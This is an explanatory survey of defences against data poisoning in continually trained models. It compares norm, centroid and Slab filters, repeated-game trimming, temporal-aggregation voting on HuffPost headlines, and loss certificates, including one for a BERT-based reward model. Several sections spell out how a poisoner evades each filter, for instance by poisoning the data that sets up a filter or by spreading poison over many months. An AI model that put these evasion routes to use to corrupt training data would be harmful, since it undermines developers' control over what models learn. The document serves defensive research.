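| Labelling oracle | Its length is at most $R$ and a trusted annotator chose the label | The annotator's labels allow small pushes straight towards the target | All accepted pushes lie in a convex region that misses the target's direction |
| Distance to centroid | It lies within $\tau$ of its class average | The filter accepts an all-zero example | No accepted example pushes towards the target |
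| Slab | It lies close to its class average, measured only along the line between the two averages | The filter accepts an all-zero example | No accepted example pushes towards the target along that line |

The norm filter fails because it limits the size of an example but not its direction. The poisoner places each example on the line from the current model to the target, and each one moves the model at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 5%, 45 examples cover 90% of the original distance and 90 cover 99%. Halving the size limit only about doubles the number of examples needed, and it also rejects more clean examples.

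Gradient clipping has the same weakness in this model. The norm of an example's gradient never exceeds the norm of the example, so a norm filter already limits the size of every update. A poisoner can get around this limit by making many small updates, as in Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack on clipped gradients.

Between the rapid and impossible cases, the size of each poisoned example can matter in unexpected ways. Suppose a model has a single parameter at 0.5, the target is 1 and the step size is 1. If the poisoner can choose any size, one example of size about 1.63 is enough. If the filter accepts only size 10, the poisoner needs at least 8 examples, and at size 20 at least 551, because the model already classifies such large examples confidently and hardly moves. If the filter accepts only size 2.5, the first example overshoots to about 1.06, and every later one moves the model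 further from the target.

The researchers did not test the labelling oracle because they had no suitable labelling functions for their datasets. Most protective poisoning is correctly labelled, so an honest annotator would approve it anyway.

### Why Slab works better than distance

Suppose positive examples average +1 on one feature and negative examples average −1. Another 100 features are unrelated to the class, and every feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical clean example is then about 5 away from its class average, almost entirely because of the uninformative features. A centroid filter that keeps such examples must also accept a "positive" example with the value −3 on the informative feature, which pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

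Slab ignores the 100 uninformative features and can reject every example that is more than 1 away from its class average on the informative feature. This filter keeps about 95% of the clean examples, and no example it accepts can push the informative feature's parameter the wrong way. The poisoner can't reverse the model, but it can still push the other 100 parameters in any direction. Accuracy may therefore suffer, because the theorem only rules out the poisoner reaching a particular target.

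The tests used breast-cancer records with 9 features, film reviews with 100, and two sets of small pictures with 784. When the poisoner added its examples at the end of the stream, Slab kept it from reaching its target even with thresholds that retained 70–80% of the clean examples. In a more realistic test, the poisoner controlled a random 10% of the positions in the stream, and the error was the share of clean examples that the trainer misclassified as they arrived. Slab gave the lowest error on all four datasets. The norm filter gave the highest, though the centroid filter did no better on film reviews. Slab also kept the error low when the poisoner controlled 20% of the stream.

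The best thresholds usually discarded 10% or 30% of the clean examples. Stricter thresholds left the model with too little to learn from, and looser ones let the poison in quickly. A trainer has to choose a threshold without knowing how much poison is coming.

### When clean data can outpace the poison

How well a filter holds up over many rounds also depends on the task. The same study constructs two extreme cases in which the trainer uses only a norm filter and the poisoner can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

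The easy task has one feature, which is either +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. A single clean example is enough to learn this rule, so the poisoner can't cause errors on more than about 10% of the clean examples, however long the stream is.

The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. A poisoned example can combine 1,000 features and spoil all their parameters at once, while the ten clean examples that follow repair at most ten of them. With probability above 99%, this poisoner causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

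The real datasets followed the same order. Clean data quickly reversed the poison's effect on the breast-cancer records, which were the easiest to learn. On film reviews with a weak filter, the poisoner caused more errors than it had added examples. Both results are for linear models, and the researchers left neural networks to future work.

### Poison in the data that set up the filter

The centroid and Slab filters need class averages, which the trainer has to calculate from some initial data. The main analysis assumes these data are clean. The 2019 version of *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* also tested what happens when they aren't, with 5, 10 or 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

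To get past the centroid filter, the poisoner adds copies of an example that pulls a class average towards zero, so that the filter starts to accept the all-zero example. With 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the average reaches zero if the poisoned example points the opposite way and is five times as long as the clean average. This condition is easy to meet when clean examples vary a lot, because their average is then much shorter than a typical example. At this poisoning rate, the filter failed completely on both image datasets and on film reviews.

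Against Slab, the poisoner instead tries to rotate the line between the two averages, so that the filter measures along the wrong direction. The attack did moderate to serious damage on some datasets, but every dataset still had some threshold that gave high accuracy. The trainer needs clean test data to find that threshold.

In these experiments, the trainer calculates the averages once and never updates them. A trainer whose data change over the years would have to recalculate them, which gives the poisoner another chance each time. Suppose all clean examples are at 0, the filter accepts anything within 1 of its centre, and the trainer recalculates the centre from each accepted release. The poisoner controls a share $p$ of each release and puts all its examples at the far edge. The centre then moves outwards, but the clean examples hold it back, and it settles at

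$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The centre stops at 0.11 with 10% poison and at 0.5 with a third. With half, it approaches 1, where the clean examples are on the edge of rejection. Real clean examples vary, so the filter would reject some of them earlier, and each rejection would raise the poison's share of the remaining data. In this simplified case, recalculating the filter is fairly safe when poison is a small minority of the data but dangerous when it is close to half.

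### Trimming as a repeated game

A trainer can defend itself by *trimming*, which means discarding every value beyond a threshold. If the poisoner adapts, the trainer can choose the threshold with future rounds in mind. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. In the game, the trainer collects the same amount of data in every round. The poisoner can control many accounts, and it knows the previous round's threshold and how the trainer judges data quality.

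When poison gets through, the poisoner gains $P$ and the trainer loses the same amount. The trainer also loses $T$ by trimming, because trimming removes honest values. Removing mild poison would lose the trainer more than it saves, which sets a lower limit on sensible thresholds. The upper limit is the most extreme value that the trainer expects the poisoner to risk. Within this range, a "soft" poisoner adds mild values and a "hard" one adds extreme values, while a "soft" trainer removes only extreme values and a "hard" one removes milder ones too.

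Fu and colleagues assume that hard poison does more harm than hard trimming, and that both cost far more than their soft versions. The numbers below are an illustration that fits those assumptions, with harms of 10 and 2 from poison and costs of 8 and 1 from trimming. Each cell gives the trainer's payoff and then the poisoner's. (One cell in the paper's own payoff matrix has its signs reversed, so the table follows the definitions in its text.)

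| | Soft poisoner | Hard poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Soft trainer | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| Hard trainer | −8, 0 | −8, 0 |

In a single round, the poisoner never does worse by using hard poison, and a trainer who expects hard poison prefers the choice that yields −8 to the one that yields −11. The trainer therefore ends up with −8 and the poisoner with 0, although both would prefer the outcome that gives them −3 and 2 respectively. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each act in their own interest both do worse than if they had cooperated.

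Repetition makes the better outcome possible, because the trainer can respond to extreme poison by trimming hard in later rounds. In the example, the poisoner gains an extra 8 from one round of extreme poison and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so the threat works only if the punishment lasts more than four rounds. It also works only if nobody knows which round is the last. In a known final round, the poisoner would use extreme poison because no punishment could follow. The trainer would then have no reason to trim lightly in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier round.

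To analyse the endless version, Fu and colleagues borrow the *principle of least action* from physics, which says that a system follows a path that makes a certain total stationary, usually its minimum. They treat the two players' accumulated payoffs as positions and the rounds as time, and derive two trimming strategies, Tit-for-tat and Elastic. They report that both were effective on real datasets, in tests that included clustering, classification and a survey system in which users add random noise to their answers for privacy. Poisoners who departed from the rational strategy gained less. But the model takes the physical principle as an axiom, and real poisoners may not follow it.

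In the cooperative outcome, the trainer also accepts a little poison in every round. This is reasonable for a survey average, where a small distortion stays small. It is much riskier for a model in which small doses build up, or in which a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. Stricter trimming afterwards would not deter a poisoner who needs only one bad model, for example during an election week.

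### Using dates to limit the poison's reach

Filters depend on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones. Wang and Feizi instead use the date on which each example became available. Their guarantees assume a limit on how early the poisoning starts or how long it lasts, but not on the number of poisoned examples.

Let $D$ be the clean training set and $f(D,x_0)$ the answer that a model trained on $D$ gives to a test input $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$. The poisoner may insert examples and remove clean ones. The trainer's method is robust to an earliness of $\tau$ at this input if

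$$f\big((D\setminus D_{\text{remove}})\cup D_{\text{insert}},\,x_0\big)=y_0$$

for every choice of insertions and removals with an earliness of at most $\tau$. Robustness to duration has the same definition with duration in place of earliness.

Their defence, *temporal aggregation*, works as follows:

1. At the end of each period, the trainer trains one new model, using only the data from the last $n$ periods.
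2. It keeps the earlier models unchanged.
3. For each new input, the latest $k$ models vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

The trainer has to train each model from scratch. If each model were made by updating the previous one, poison from one month could affect all later votes and the guarantee would fail.

### One vote, worked through

Suppose the trainer trains one model a month on that month's headlines alone, so $n=1$, and the latest 11 models, numbered from oldest to newest, vote on a new headline. Models 3 and 8 predict "travel" and the other nine predict "politics". The trainer only needs to know which models the poisoner could have changed, not what the poisoner did. In the worst case, all of those models predict "travel".

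| When the poisoning took place | Models it could change | Worst-case vote, politics to travel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 4 months | 8 to 11 | 6 to 5 | Politics holds |
| Latest 5 months | 7 to 11 | 5 to 6 | No guarantee |
| Any 3 months in a row | Any 3 neighbours | 6 to 5 | Politics holds |
| Any 4 months in a row | Any 4 neighbours, such as 4 to 7 | 5 to 6 | No guarantee |

The prediction is therefore safe against poisoning with an earliness of up to four months or a duration of up to three. If the trainer used two months of data for each model, a poisoned month would affect two models. Three months of poisoning could then change four votes, so the same 9–2 vote would guarantee safety only against poisoning with a duration of up to two months. The earliness guarantee would stay at four months, because poison from the latest four months would still affect only the latest four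 models.

Neither guarantee covers a slow poisoner, who could post one bad headline a month for 11 months and might poison all 11 models. In the proof, a month with one poisoned headline counts the same as a month with ten thousand, so a poisoner can affect more months by spreading its headlines out. This defence is therefore weakest against a patient poisoner with few accounts, and a filter may also miss one headline a month.

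Duration can overstate the damage from a poisoner who stops and starts, because it includes the clean months between the first poisoned month and the last. Poisoning only months 3 and 10 counts as a duration of eight months, which is beyond the guarantee in the example. But if each model trains on one month of data, this attack can change only two votes, and the 9–2 majority would survive any three changed votes. A trainer who expects scattered attacks should therefore count only the poisoned months.

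Wang and Feizi's guarantee covers every possible set of poisoned examples within the time limit, including a set that the poisoner chose month by month after studying each new model. This is wider than the attack their paper sets up, in which, as *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) notes, the poisoner poisons the whole dataset in a single attempt and does not adapt.

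### What the dates protect on real headlines

Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between February 2012 and December 2017, an average of about 2,700 a month. The model sorts each headline into one of 41 categories. The first 36 months are used only for training. Each later month's headlines serve as test data for models trained on earlier months, and the score is the share of headlines that the models classify correctly with a guarantee against a given earliness or duration. The researchers ran no attacks, since the guarantee follows from the votes.

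News changes quickly enough that training on old data can lower accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy for a single model trained on the latest month or on longer periods.

| Category | Latest month | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
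| College | 42.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

When each model was trained on one month of data and 24 models voted, the trainer kept most of its clean accuracy. A sizable share of the test headlines had a guarantee against poisoning that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. Adding more models strengthened the guarantees but slightly lowered accuracy, because the additional models were older. Training each model on more months of data weakened the guarantee against long attacks and also slightly lowered accuracy.

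A majority vote also limits how much poisoning the trainer can withstand. Even if all 24 models agree, the answer is no longer safe once the poisoner can change half of them. To withstand a full year of poisoning, the trainer would need more than two years of models, some of them badly out of date on world news.

The extra computation is small. The trainer makes one new model per month, which it would probably do anyway, and the models differ only in a small final layer. They all share RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that turns headlines into numbers. The guarantee assumes that RoBERTa is fixed and clean, but poison in its training data could affect all 24 votes at once.

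The dates have to be reliable. Wang and Feizi suggest that a trainer that collects data continuously can use the date on which it first saw each example. This doesn't help with an archive that the trainer downloads all at once, because every example would have the same date.

### A bound on long-run damage

Temporal aggregation gives no guarantee against a poisoner who never stops, which is the case Bose and colleagues consider. Each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, indefinitely. The poisoner sees the model's entire history before choosing what to insert, and can pick any example from an allowed set, such as all inputs up to a certain length. Bose and colleagues aim to find an upper limit, or *certificate*, on the model's long-run average loss.

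Let $\theta$ be the current model, $z$ the poisoner's choice, $\theta'$ the model after the next update and $\ell(\theta)$ the loss the poisoner wants to raise. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the long-run average of $\ell$ is at most

$$B=\sup_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

The supremum is the largest value over all models and all allowed poison, so at every step the loss is at most $B$ plus the expected drop in $\lambda$. When the trainer adds up these bounds over many steps, the intermediate values of $\lambda$ cancel and only the first and last remain. As long as $\lambda$ doesn't grow without limit, dividing by the number of steps makes these two terms vanish in the long run, which leaves $B$ as the bound on the average loss. The proof makes no assumption about how the poisoner chooses among the allowed examples, so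 it holds for every adaptive strategy.

The one-parameter model from earlier shows how to use the formula. Suppose the trainer now updates it after every example, moving it a fifth of the way towards the new value. Clean examples are always 0. One in ten examples is poisoned and can take any value between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared error $\theta^2$. With $\lambda(\theta)=4\theta^2$, the expression in the brackets becomes

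$$-0.44\,\theta^2+0.128\,\theta z+0.016\,z^2$$

Its largest value is about 0.025, at $z=1$ and $\theta\approx 0.15$, so the long-run squared error can't exceed this whatever the poisoner does. The poisoner's best strategy is to insert 1 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.020, so the certificate is a quarter too high. A better choice of $\lambda$ brings the certificate closer to the true value, but finding a good one is the hard part for larger models.

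### Which trainers can use the certificate

Bose and colleagues calculate certificates for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and they leave deep learning to future work. In their classification tests, the trainer distinguished two classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10, and 1–5% of the examples were poisoned. They tried two attacks that follow the gradient and one that flips labels. The loss under each attack was always below the certificate, as expected, because the certificate is an upper limit on what the best poisoner could achieve and any particular attack gives only a lower limit.

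The certificates for classifiers concern the *hinge loss*, which is at least 1 for every mistake and never negative. A limit of 0.3 on the average loss therefore means the model misclassifies at most 30% of inputs in the long run. A limit above 1 does not constrain the error rate.

The trainer can also use the certificate to choose its settings. Bose and colleagues take a weighted sum of the certificate and the model's loss on clean data, and pick the step size and strength of *regularisation* that minimise it. Regularisation pulls the parameters towards zero at each update, so it gradually erases old poison, but it also erases some of what the model has learned from clean data. The trainer doesn't know its future data, so it tunes the settings on similar tasks. For example, the researchers used pairs such as 4 and 9 to tune the settings for a model that tells the digits 1 and 7 apart. Poorly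 chosen settings left models much more open to attack.

The researchers also applied the method to a reward model for helpfulness and correctness, built as a linear layer on features from BERT, an older pretrained language model. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a post from ServiceNow, the software company where one of the researchers works, says that the method can protect reward models in reinforcement learning systems. The evidence supports this only for a linear layer on fixed features, whereas most reward models in use are neural networks in which the developer trains every layer.

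The certificate assumes that poisoned examples arrive at random at a known rate, but a poisoner may control an entire release. A limit on the long-run average error also allows short periods of very poor performance. Failing completely on one day in a hundred adds at most one percentage point to a model's average error rate, but the poisoner could be targeting that day.

### Noise as a defence

Bose and colleagues tested a defence in which the trainer adds random noise to every update while estimating an average. They used 20-dimensional data, chose the noise using 10 randomly generated distributions, and tested it on 50 others. They report that under attack, the estimate was much more accurate with the right noise than with no defence, and ServiceNow repeats this result.

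The improvement is hard to reconcile with the paper's own equations. The trainer's update adds the noise to the estimate and leaves the poison's effect unchanged. Since the noise averages zero and is independent of the data, it can only increase the squared error that an ideal poisoner causes. In the one-parameter example, noise with a variance of 1 would add about 0.11 to the average squared error, more than five times the damage from the poison. The noise also adds a penalty to the paper's certificate. The measured improvement might come from how the simulated poisoner reacted to the noise, but a trainer should not rely on it until someone has explained it.

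Noise could still help in models where the update is not a simple average, for instance by making the next gradient harder for a poisoner to predict, but the test on averages provides no evidence for this. In Fowl and colleagues' experiment on protective poisoning, clipping the gradients and adding noise barely changed accuracy.

### Holding batches back and undoing the damage

A trainer can also *quarantine* each new batch, storing it for some time before training on it. If the trainer in the voting example waits two months, poison from the latest two months has reached none of the models, and the same 9–2 vote is safe against an earliness of six months instead of four. The guarantee against long attacks stays at three months, because waiting doesn't change how many models a long attack can reach.

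The drawback is that every model is two months older when the trainer uses it. The HuffPost figures suggest that this would matter for world news and much less for travel, although Wang and Feizi measured the effect of adding older headlines, not of leaving out the newest. They point out that forcing attacks to last longer gives detection methods more data to examine.

With temporal aggregation, a trainer who knows when an attack happened can undo it without retraining. If each model is trained on one month of data and month 6 turns out to be poisoned, the trainer can remove the month 6 model's vote, which changes the result from 9–2 to 8–2. After incremental updating, the trainer would have to restore a copy from before month 6 and repeat every later update on clean data.

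Wang and Feizi suggest combining the two ideas. If an attack takes many months to succeed and the trainer can reverse it soon afterwards, the poisoner gains little from a long effort and has to start again. They leave testing this to future work. The trainer would also have to notice the attack, which is difficult when the poisoner changes only a few predictions and overall accuracy stays the same.
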